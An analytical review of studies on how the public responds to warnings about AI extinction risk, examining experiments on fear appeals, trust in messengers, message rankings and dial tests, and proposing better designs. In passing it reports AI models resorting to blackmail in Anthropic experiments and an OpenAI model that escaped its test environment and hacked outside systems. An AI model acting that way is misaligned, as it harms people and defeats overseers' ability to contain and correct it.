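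The perceived-efficacy explanation comes from a mediation analysis, which tries to identify the steps between a message and its effect. In this explanation, the hopeful article made people think regulation would work, and that belief led them to support it. Random assignment can show that the article changed both answers, but not that one answer caused the other. People who trust the government may believe that regulation works and also support it, whatever they read. Others may decide they like regulation and then rate it as effective to be consistent. A researcher could test the sequence properly by adding a passage about effective regulation to a randomly chosen half of the fearful articles.

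Using only one article for each tone causes another problem. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the issue, pointed out that something other than emotion could explain the differences in the articles' effects. For instance, the hopeful article also contained more information about remedies. That information might explain its result, and a grim article that included it might do just as well.

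The experiment was also too small to show that the three articles worked equally well. With about 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two articles extends about 0.16 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for one of them. Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution, having tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

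### Confidence in safety testing

Hou and colleagues recruited Americans without a background in computer science or AI between January and May 2026. One group read what the team called the Doomsday packet, which contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The packet covered more than extinction, including offensive tweets by a chatbot and the spread of false information.

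The 97 people in the analysis answered questions before and after reading. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and their view of AI's impact on society worsened by 0.40 points. The team reported Bayes factors of 36.87 for the first change and 147,324 for the second.

A **Bayes factor** compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first hypothesis was that average confidence in safety testing did not change, and the second was that it changed by some unknown amount, more likely small than large. A Bayes factor of 36.87 means the observed answers were about 37 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. The team treated values between one-third and 3 as inconclusive and values above 10 as strong evidence.

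A Bayes factor of 37 makes a change 37 times as likely as no change only if the two seemed equally likely beforehand. Someone who at first thought "no change" four times as likely should now favour a change by about 9 to 1. The Bayes factor also isn't evidence of what caused any change.

The questions themselves could have caused an apparent fall in confidence. Before reading, people rated how far testing could eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they rated how far it could prevent harmful use, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Everyone answered the same questions in the same order. If people generally trust testing less to prevent false statements than to eliminate flaws, their confidence would seem to fall even if they had read nothing.

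When the team analyzed the Doomsday packet, they did not compare its readers with any other group. But four other groups in the experiment answered the same questions before and after reading neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. The researchers published the average changes in an appendix, so the groups can be compared. All figures are points on five-point scales.

| Articles | Confidence in safety testing | Positive view of AI's impact on society | Concern about losing control of AI |
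|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday packet | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.18 | +0.13 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.27 | +0.13 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.16 | +0.10 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.69 |

Confidence in safety testing rose in all four neutral groups, so the change of questions does not explain why it fell among people who read the Doomsday packet. The average rise was about 0.18 points, which puts the gap between the Doomsday group and the neutral groups at about 0.50 points.

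The share of that gap due to the Doomsday packet depends on why confidence rose in the neutral groups. If the later questions simply drew more favourable answers, the packet lowered confidence by the full 0.50 points. If the neutral articles were reassuring, the packet's effect compared with reading nothing would be closer to 0.32. Judging by the reported p-values, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The packet therefore probably lowered confidence, though by an uncertain amount.

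The decline in people's view of AI's impact on society is easier to interpret, because people answered the same question before and after. Here too, the neutral groups moved slightly in the opposite direction.

The before-and-after comparison in the last column is misleading because the questions changed. Concern about losing control fell in every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe. But the first set of questions included whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to agree with, while the second asked whether humans might become unable to turn AI off. People who read the Doomsday packet were more concerned about losing control than those who read neutral articles, although the size of the gap depends heavily on which neutral articles are used.

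The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the team excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which removed 3 of 100 people from the Doomsday group but 38 of 200 from one of the neutral groups. Exclusions after random assignment can make groups less alike. Second, people who read three alarming articles between two sets of questions may have guessed what the researchers expected.

Even if the fall is real, it shows that people thought one remedy would be less effective, not that they became fatalistic. A person who learns that AI models resort to blackmail may reasonably trust testing less and want stricter laws, but Hou and colleagues did not ask about laws. Still, a warning that weakens trust in testing could backfire for a campaign that proposes mandatory safety testing, unless the warning also explains how better tests would help.

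### Gloomy messages about climate change

Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 messages and exercises about climate change in an experiment with 59,440 people from 63 countries. One of the messages was gloomy and told people that worries about melting glaciers were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other message did. But it lowered effort on a task that paid for real trees. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page funded one tree. The researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action* that the gloomy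 message had no effect on climate beliefs or support for climate policies.

They also wrote there that gloom can "induce helplessness", but their paper suggests helplessness only as one possible reason for the lower effort. People who read the gloomy message rated how helpless they felt before and after, but the main results do not show whether those ratings rose, or whether the people who felt most helpless planted the fewest trees.

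Lack of time is a simpler explanation. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and the planting task came near the end of the survey, when people who had already spent several minutes on a message may have wanted to finish. When the researchers adjusted for time, some messages still seemed to reduce planting, so time may not explain everything.

The tree-planting result is a poor guide to AI warnings because the task measured private effort that contributes very little to solving a global problem. AI campaigns mostly ask people to support laws and pressure politicians, so policy support is the closer comparison. On average, the gloomy message had no effect on policy support. Another message, which described successful collective action, raised it among people with moderate to strong belief in climate change. This is consistent with Witte's emphasis on remedies,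 although nobody tested the two messages together.

The average also did not show that policy support fell among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it. This result may matter more for AI, because people who doubt that AI could cause extinction may be much more common. Average belief in climate change was about 86 on a 100-point scale, so doubters were a small part of the sample. If people who doubt the risk from AI react in the same way, an extinction warning could lower their support for regulation while raising it among people who already worry. The average rise in Johanna's experiment does not rule this out.

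A new trial should help separate discouragement from lack of time. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a plan to give thousands of Americans information about the projected effects of climate change, then let them choose whether to keep a cash bonus or use it to reduce carbon emissions. Giving up the bonus costs money but takes no extra time. The researchers predict that information about climate impacts alone will increase support for moderate policies, such as product labels, but not change support for costly ones, such as bans on fossil fuels.

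## Testing whether extinction warnings cost the messenger trust

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people trust a named advocate or campaign group less after an extinction warning. Researchers have measured trust in AI systems, the credibility of a frightening article, and the public standing of AI scientists. None of these is a substitute for measuring trust in the person who gives the warning, and that person may even want some of these ratings to fall.

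### Four kinds of trust

A warning can change how much people trust AI systems, the companies that build them, AI scientists, and the people who campaign about the danger.

| Object of trust | Example of a question | Meaning of a fall after an extinction warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Would you rely on a chatbot's answer about your health? | Often the purpose of the warning |
| AI companies | Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | Useful to a campaign for regulation, but harmful to a company executive who gives the warning |
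| AI scientists | Are scientists who work on AI trustworthy? | Unclear, because some build the systems, some warn about them, and some do both |
| Campaigners | Is this person honest? Does this person know the subject? | Backlash, if people who saw no warning trust the campaigner more |

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave 384 people structured information about the risks of asking a language model about their health, and gave 116 others none. Average trust in language models was 2.73 among those who received the information and 3.13 among the others, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. Both groups were about equally confident in deciding when to rely on such a system. Lower trust was a reasonable response to the warning, since language models do make mistakes about health.

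Trust in AI companies is already weak. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. American adults surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) ranked technology companies fourth among the bodies that should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. This distrust helps campaigners who want outside regulation, but it also means that when the head of an AI company gives the warning, the audience already doubts the speaker.

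A messenger can also lose support while the cause gains it. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment comparing reactions to extreme and moderate climate protests. The extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act, but lowered their support for the activists. This result may not apply to extinction warnings, which disrupt nobody, because people may have objected more to the disruption than to the message. Still, researchers would have missed one of the two effects if they had asked only about climate change or only about the activists.

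### A less credible article

The closest experimental evidence comes from the Oxford dissertation, in which participants rated the fearful article as less credible than the hopeful one. Johanna's analysis suggests that the lower credibility reduced perceived risk but the fear the article caused raised it by more, so people can apparently doubt an article somewhat and still come away more worried.

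Participants rated the credibility of the article, not of the person or group behind it. Someone who finds one article overdramatic may not think less of its author, or may forget who wrote it.

The comparison also has no baseline, because people in the control group read no article and so had nothing to rate. The ratings show that a fearful article was less credible than a hopeful one, which is a reason to prefer the hopeful one. They cannot show whether the fearful article made the messenger less credible than saying nothing would have. To test that, a researcher would have to show the control group the messenger's name and a line of biography, then ask them how honest and competent that person seems.

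Changes in belief give some indirect evidence about whether extinction warnings reduce trust in the messenger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk and debate at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Among 89 attendees who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

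The newcomers presumably found the case for concern credible, at least that evening. The experts' reaction is more worrying for a campaigner, since experts advise governments and talk to journalists. But the audience was only 89 people who had chosen to attend, few of them experts, and someone can lower their estimate of the risk without thinking less of the speakers. The surveys covered the probability of catastrophe, people's confidence in their estimates, and whether the risk should be a global priority. Two more questions, about the speakers, would have provided some of the missing evidence.

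### Distrust of AI without any warning

People distrust AI even when nobody mentions extinction. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 people from a representative American panel to read about advances in AI or in other sciences. Each person read three short texts, one each on language, medicine and dating, and rated the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided."

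| Subject | AI text | Non-AI text | Difference in trust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Chatbots as romantic partners | Hormones and romantic love | −1.22 |

The two large gaps come from badly matched pairs of texts. A romantic chatbot is a product that people may dislike, while the role of hormones in love is a scientific finding, so trusting one means something different from trusting the other. The medical texts are more alike, since both describe a new way to fight cancer, and the gap between them was the smallest. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of modest distrust of AI than of strong distrust.

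In a mediation analysis, Nikolova and Angrisani estimated that fear accounted for about 16% of the difference in trust for language (0.12 of 0.75 standard deviations), about 10% for dating and about 7% for medicine. Everyone read about some advance, so the results cannot show whether the AI texts lowered trust compared with reading nothing. They do show that a campaigner who finds the public suspicious of AI should not assume that extinction warnings are the cause.

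### Warnings from executives in dial tests

Engagious, a company that tests political and commercial messages, came closer to testing particular messengers. It used dial testing, in which a small group listens to a script and each person turns a handheld dial up or down to show their reaction from moment to moment. Researchers can then see which passages the group responded to well or badly, and discuss them with the participants. The method is good for finding weak lines in a speech, but without a control group it cannot detect backlash.

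Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

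For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable".

The swap may not fully explain the improvement. The second script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics less resistant. It replaced a weak claim, that AI makes people dumber, with a more popular one, that AI is dehumanising. Engagious published neither the group sizes nor the dial scores, so nobody outside the company can judge how large the improvement was or how much of it might be due to chance.

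The tests also do not show whether the warnings harmed the executives' reputations, since a warning can fail to persuade people without making them trust the speaker less. Conservatives may have already distrusted Musk, Altman or Amodei, and because the script named all three together, the tests cannot link conservatives' reaction to any one of them. The failed argument did not appear to hurt the campaign's proposals either. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

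Still, the tests suggest that describing incidents is a practical way to make a warning depend less on the messenger. Listeners can look up an incident to check whether it happened and consider what it implies, but if they hear only that three executives are worried, they have to decide whether to trust the executives.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

If many people distrusted those who warn of extinction, some should give that distrust as a reason for rejecting the warning. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities showed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement to 1,101 Americans recruited through Prolific and asked whether they agreed with it and why. They then sorted the comments from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could fall under several.

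| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The reported themes do not include distrust of the signatories. The closest is science fiction, which about ten people mentioned. One wrote that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", a judgement on the messengers' competence, not their honesty. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about the dangers of AI and said nothing had happened in the 39 years since.

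This is weak evidence that distrust was rare. The statement named nobody, so people who did not know who had signed it had no signatory to distrust. Its wording also invited the most common objection by placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people replied that AI was less serious than those dangers, but they could believe that and still want strict rules for AI. Some people who denied that AI would cause extinction were still concerned about its other risks.

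Rethink Priorities acknowledges that self-reported reasons can be unreliable. People often do not know why they hold an opinion, and when asked they may give a reason that sounds sensible. Someone might reject the statement because they dislike technology executives but write about climate change instead, and answering that objection would not change their mind. A researcher could test for hidden distrust by showing the signatories' names to a randomly chosen half of the participants and comparing how many in each half agreed with the statement.

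### The low standing of AI scientists

Critics' most striking numbers come from surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In results published in 2024, 28% of Americans agreed that AI scientists were trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists and 59% for scientists in general. Only 12% had "a great deal" or "a lot" of trust in AI scientists to act in the best interest of people like them, compared with 39% for climate scientists.

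In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared the three groups using 13 statements that respondents rated from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores on five of them, and higher scores are always more favourable.

| What respondents rated | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
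| Competence | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Not causing unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefiting people like the respondent | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the low overall rating of AI scientists mainly to a perceived lack of prudence, particularly the belief that their work causes unintended consequences. That item had the lowest score and the widest gap with climate scientists, 0.66 points. But the gaps in trustworthiness (0.65) and shared values (0.64) were almost as wide, so the problem goes beyond prudence. The public seems to regard AI scientists as nearly as competent as climate scientists but considerably less trustworthy.

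These figures cannot show that extinction warnings lowered trust in AI scientists, because there are no ratings from before the Center for AI Safety's statement. The Center first asked about AI scientists in February 2024, more than eight months after it. Average ratings did not change significantly between then and February 2025, which is evidence against a steady loss of trust over that year but does not rule out a sudden loss in 2023.

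News habits also explained little of the variation in how people rated AI scientists. Together with political ideology, the outlets people followed accounted for about 7% of it in 2025, compared with 49% for climate scientists in 2023. But Walter and colleagues recorded those habits in March 2023, before the statement appeared, and whether someone watches Fox News doesn't show whether they ever heard an extinction warning. The team leaves open whether media exposure causes these opinions.

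The phrase "AI scientists" covers Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction, as well as researchers who dismiss the idea and engineers who build the systems. A respondent convinced by Hinton would have good reason to say that AI science causes unintended consequences, so a successful warning could lower the rating of AI scientists.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. They could have been thinking of many harms other than extinction, such as lost jobs, false information or biased software.

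Climate scientists have warned of disaster for decades and still rate well above AI scientists on trustworthiness, so repeated warnings evidently do not have to ruin a profession's average reputation. Such warnings may still divide the public. On the combined five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, while the gap for AI scientists was only 0.28 points in 2025. If extinction warnings became a partisan cause, AI scientists' average rating might barely change even as one side stopped listening to them.

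### Whether the warning is a sales pitch

The accusation most likely to damage a messenger's reputation for honesty is that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. The strongest version, which *Prospect* published in October 2026, is that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story on the public. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists accept the story because they assume that the people who build the technology must understand it best. Another version, described in the essay *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, is that executives talk about extinction to postpone regulation indefinitely.

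Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies have to persuade investors that their product is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. On this view, describing the risk works as advertising even if the risk is real and the speaker is sincere.

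The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that many of the people giving them have nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Musk warned of the danger for years before founding xAI. Even for executives, frightening the public is a risky way to advertise. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that bleak warnings may help with fundraising but put off consumers, and may encourage voters to demand regulation. It also acknowledges that the executives may be honest.

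These replies address the charge of bad faith, but Serazio's argument is about the warnings' effects. A survey experiment can test whether a warning makes the company more attractive and whether it makes the executive seem less honest, though it cannot reveal the executive's motives. The two effects may work against each other, since a person who recognises a sales pitch is less likely to buy. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of harm, which gives Serazio's argument some support, but a person can believe that AI can do damage without wanting to invest in it.

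A suitable experiment would need four groups. Two would read a statement by the head of an AI company, and two a statement by a university researcher with no financial stake in AI. For each messenger, one group would read an extinction warning and the other an uncontroversial passage about the history of computing. The warning would have the same wording for both messengers. Participants would see the messenger's name, job and financial interests, then rate the messenger's honesty and competence. They would also receive a small bonus to keep or invest in AI companies, and would say whether they supported safety rules that would cost those companies money.

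If the warning works as advertising, people who read the executive's warning will invest more than people who read the executive's passage on computing. If it makes people suspicious, they will rate the executive as less honest. If the warning lowers the executive's perceived honesty but not the researcher's, the conflict of interest is the likely cause. If it lowers both equally, people are reacting to the warning itself, and a more independent messenger would not help.

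To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the executive's loss of perceived honesty and the researcher's, the experiment would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or 3,100 in all. Detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations for the executive alone would take half as many per group. The experiment should also use several real executives and academics, so that the result does not depend on what people already think of any one of them.

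Members of the public investing a small bonus are a poor substitute for the investors Serazio has in mind, who commit billions of dollars and can question executives in private. To test the claim about fundraising, researchers would need a separate sample of professional investors, who would read the same statements and then value the same company.

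## Comparing extinction with other themes

The strongest published case against extinction framing is a ranking of messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). 1,063 Americans chose the messages about AI most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs and children ranked highest, and extinction ranked lowest. This suggests that extinction is a weaker theme than the alternatives, but it cannot show that extinction warnings backfire, because participants compared the messages only with one another and not with receiving no message.

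### The ranking of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In an online survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

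Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children came next and performed the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people tended to pick those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling.

In the paper's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last of six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract overstates this by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the paper's publishers, repeats the claim.

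Trippenbach and colleagues had no obvious reason to make the extinction theme look weak. They consider extinction from AI a real danger and want laws to prevent it, but they doubt whether warnings about it can build a popular movement.

Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One of the mental health messages read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so low that the theme's average rose to zero, the midpoint of the scale, when the team left it out. One clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. To solve this problem, researchers would need to test more messages rather than survey more people.

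The top ranking of jobs also calls for some caution, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs can therefore rank first without leading people to act politically.

### How best-worst scaling works

The team used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose a question shows one message each about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and someone picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. From these two choices, researchers can rank the messages in five of the six possible pairs, all except children and inequality. Ratings from 1 to 10 often provide less information, because many people give everything a high score.

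Each person sees 60 messages in all (15 × 4), so each of the 18 messages appears about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times in the whole survey. A simple score takes the number of times people pick a message as most compelling, subtracts the number of times they pick it as least compelling, and divides by the number of times it appears. To use invented numbers, an extinction message with 600 picks as most compelling and 1,300 as least compelling would score:

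(600 − 1,300) ÷ 3,540 = −0.20

A jobs message with 1,300 and 500 picks would score +0.23.

Every question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. If some score above zero, others must score below it, even if all 18 would persuade people to act. A negative score means only that a message did worse than the average message in the same survey.

The next table, also with invented numbers, shows why such a ranking cannot detect backlash. Suppose 50% of people who read nothing would sign a petition for AI regulation.

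| Message | Would sign, if extinction helps | Would sign, if extinction backfires | Rank in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 62% | 54% | 1 |
| Children | 60% | 52% | 2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 57% | 49% | 3 |
| Extinction | 55% | 47% | 4 |

In one case the extinction message gains 5 percentage points compared with no message, and in the other it loses 3. The order of the messages and the gaps between them are the same in both cases, so a best-worst survey would give the same result.

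People may also be wrong about what would move them. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes a test of climate adverts on social media with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. When researchers asked people which messages would motivate them, they chose gentle and polite ones. But in the test itself, on 350,000 people, urgent messages, pictures of local flooding and direct instructions worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. The adverts differed in tone and imagery but described the same danger, so the results do not suggest that warnings about extinction would work better than warnings about jobs. They do show that ranking messages by how compelling people find them can give a different order from ranking them by what people do in response.

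Trippenbach and colleagues add some behavioural evidence from Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and the British summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. But Google's charts scale every term to the highest peak among those compared, so a large spike in searches for "AI suicide" makes the other terms look flat. The team also acknowledges that searches are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

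### Three explanations for extinction's low rank

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for any of these reasons in the case of AI, and they did not design their ranking to distinguish between them.

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by defending their self-esteem and worldview. The team infers that most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", much as Witte's model predicts for frightening messages without a remedy. But weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and that theme did better than inequality and mental health. In focus groups about children, people kept mentioning teenagers who had died by suicide, and the team took this as a sign of that theme's strength.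 If avoiding thoughts of death were the main problem, it should have weakened both of these themes too.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. AI systems that help build better AI systems might advance this way, so a person with the bias may find a forecast of takeover within a few years absurd. The bias could explain disbelief in a short timeline, but not in a warning that gives no date. Testing this explanation would require pairs of extinction messages that differ only in whether they depend on rapid growth.

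The remaining explanation is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The success of the jobs and children themes fits this explanation. The low scores for inequality and mental health fit it less well, since many people have personal experience of both. Harm to jobs and children also seems more likely and closer in time than extinction.

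The paper's discussion of nuclear war suggests that personal reference matters more than fear of death. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, influenced public opinion and policy, although few messages remind people of death more forcefully. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that audiences knew the images of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If this explanation is right, people can respond to a warning of mass death when they can picture it, so campaigners might improve extinction messages by making them more concrete.

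### Making a distant risk personal

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way of doing this for other risks. They built an AI system that asks about a person's circumstances, then helps the person write a story about their own life after an imagined event. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the imagined event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites.

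The researchers randomly assigned people to write such a story, to read an expert's story on the same issue, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of the personal story compared with each alternative, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
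| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support | Expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support | Unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy support much more for satellites. Part of that difference may come from the questions, since the first experiment measured policy support with two items and the second with seven. Still, people can come to feel that a risk is much closer without changing what they want the government to do about it.

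For science funding, the personal story raised policy support among people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. The effect on everyone else was close to zero. Loss of control over AI is also unfamiliar to many people, so there is some reason to try personal stories on that topic.

Neither experiment concerned AI risk, and extinction is an awkward subject for a story about one's own future. A researcher could instead have people write about the events leading up to it, such as the day an AI system shuts down the hospital where they work. Another group would read about the same events happening to strangers. If extinction ranks low because it lacks personal reference, the writers should be more willing to act than the readers.

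### Whether extinction arguments move people at all

A theme can rank last and still persuade people. In Johanna's Oxford experiment, all three articles about catastrophic AI risk raised support for a federal regulator compared with reading nothing. That comparison is better evidence on backlash than any ranking of messages, but it does not show how many people became less supportive.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports survey responses from people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, followed by a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Of the 89 who answered both surveys, 29 (33%) moved to a higher range, 6 (7%) moved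 to a lower one, and 54 (61%) did not change.

The average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges.

Even the six people who lowered their estimates may not have reacted against the warning. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. Some of the six may have found these convincing. Others may have been unsure between two ranges and picked a different one the second time. A control group that heard an unrelated talk would have shown how many people change their answers without hearing the warning.

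The audience was also unusually receptive. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those did not answer the second. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would understate the backlash.

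Soares had a personal interest in the outcome because he was the speaker and had co-written both the book under discussion and the study. That does not make the counts wrong, and Kestin and Soares prominently report the unfavourable result among experts. But although attendees answered anonymously, they knew what Soares wanted them to believe, and some may have raised their estimates out of politeness.

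The fall among the ten self-described experts comes from only two of them, with a p-value of 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance. Experts had probably heard most of the arguments before, which would explain why none moved up. The survey also asked about expertise only after the talk, and people who had just rejected the speaker's case may have been readier to claim expertise.

Among people who had heard a moderate amount about the subject, 39% raised their estimates and 10% lowered them. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimates and 3% lowered them. Every group with more than one member became more concerned on average, except the ten experts.

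Reading can have a similar effect. In a pilot described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Afterwards, 52% reported being moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% reported being moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages are probably too high, because people who have just read an article may feel they ought to say it influenced them.

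### Randomised trials of competing themes

A randomised test of adverts on different themes, with a control group, could settle whether extinction warnings are only less persuasive than other themes or backfire. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI in 2025 or 2026. Campaigns and their pollsters often keep message tests private, so they may hold relevant results.

A British trial from March 2026 comes closest. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms of AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, reports these scores on an index:

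| Theme | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

This is stronger evidence than the American ranking that extinction is a weaker theme, because each participant read about a harm and then had the chance to act. More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction did worse than jobs in both studies, although they used different methods in different countries.

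Whether the index shows that the extinction text did worse than no text depends on what zero means. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab rescaled its results to the most effective theme. If zero represents people who read nothing, a score of 14 means that the extinction text helped a little, but if zero is only the bottom of a scale, the score can't show whether there was a backlash. The essay does not explain the index. It also misdescribes one of the three explanations in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which is a reason to treat its second-hand account of the trial with some caution.

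The essay supports the scores by comparing real campaigns. About 300 people joined the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the themes.

The lab had earlier sought $52,750 for message experiments in Britain and the United States through Manifund, a website where donors fund research and charitable projects. Its request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, listed the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the Climate Emergency Fund and the craigslist Charitable Fund among the lab's recent supporters, but it was written before the trial and so does not show who eventually paid for the trial. The funding matters less here than it would in a study by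 a campaign group with a preferred message, because the lab registered its plans in advance.

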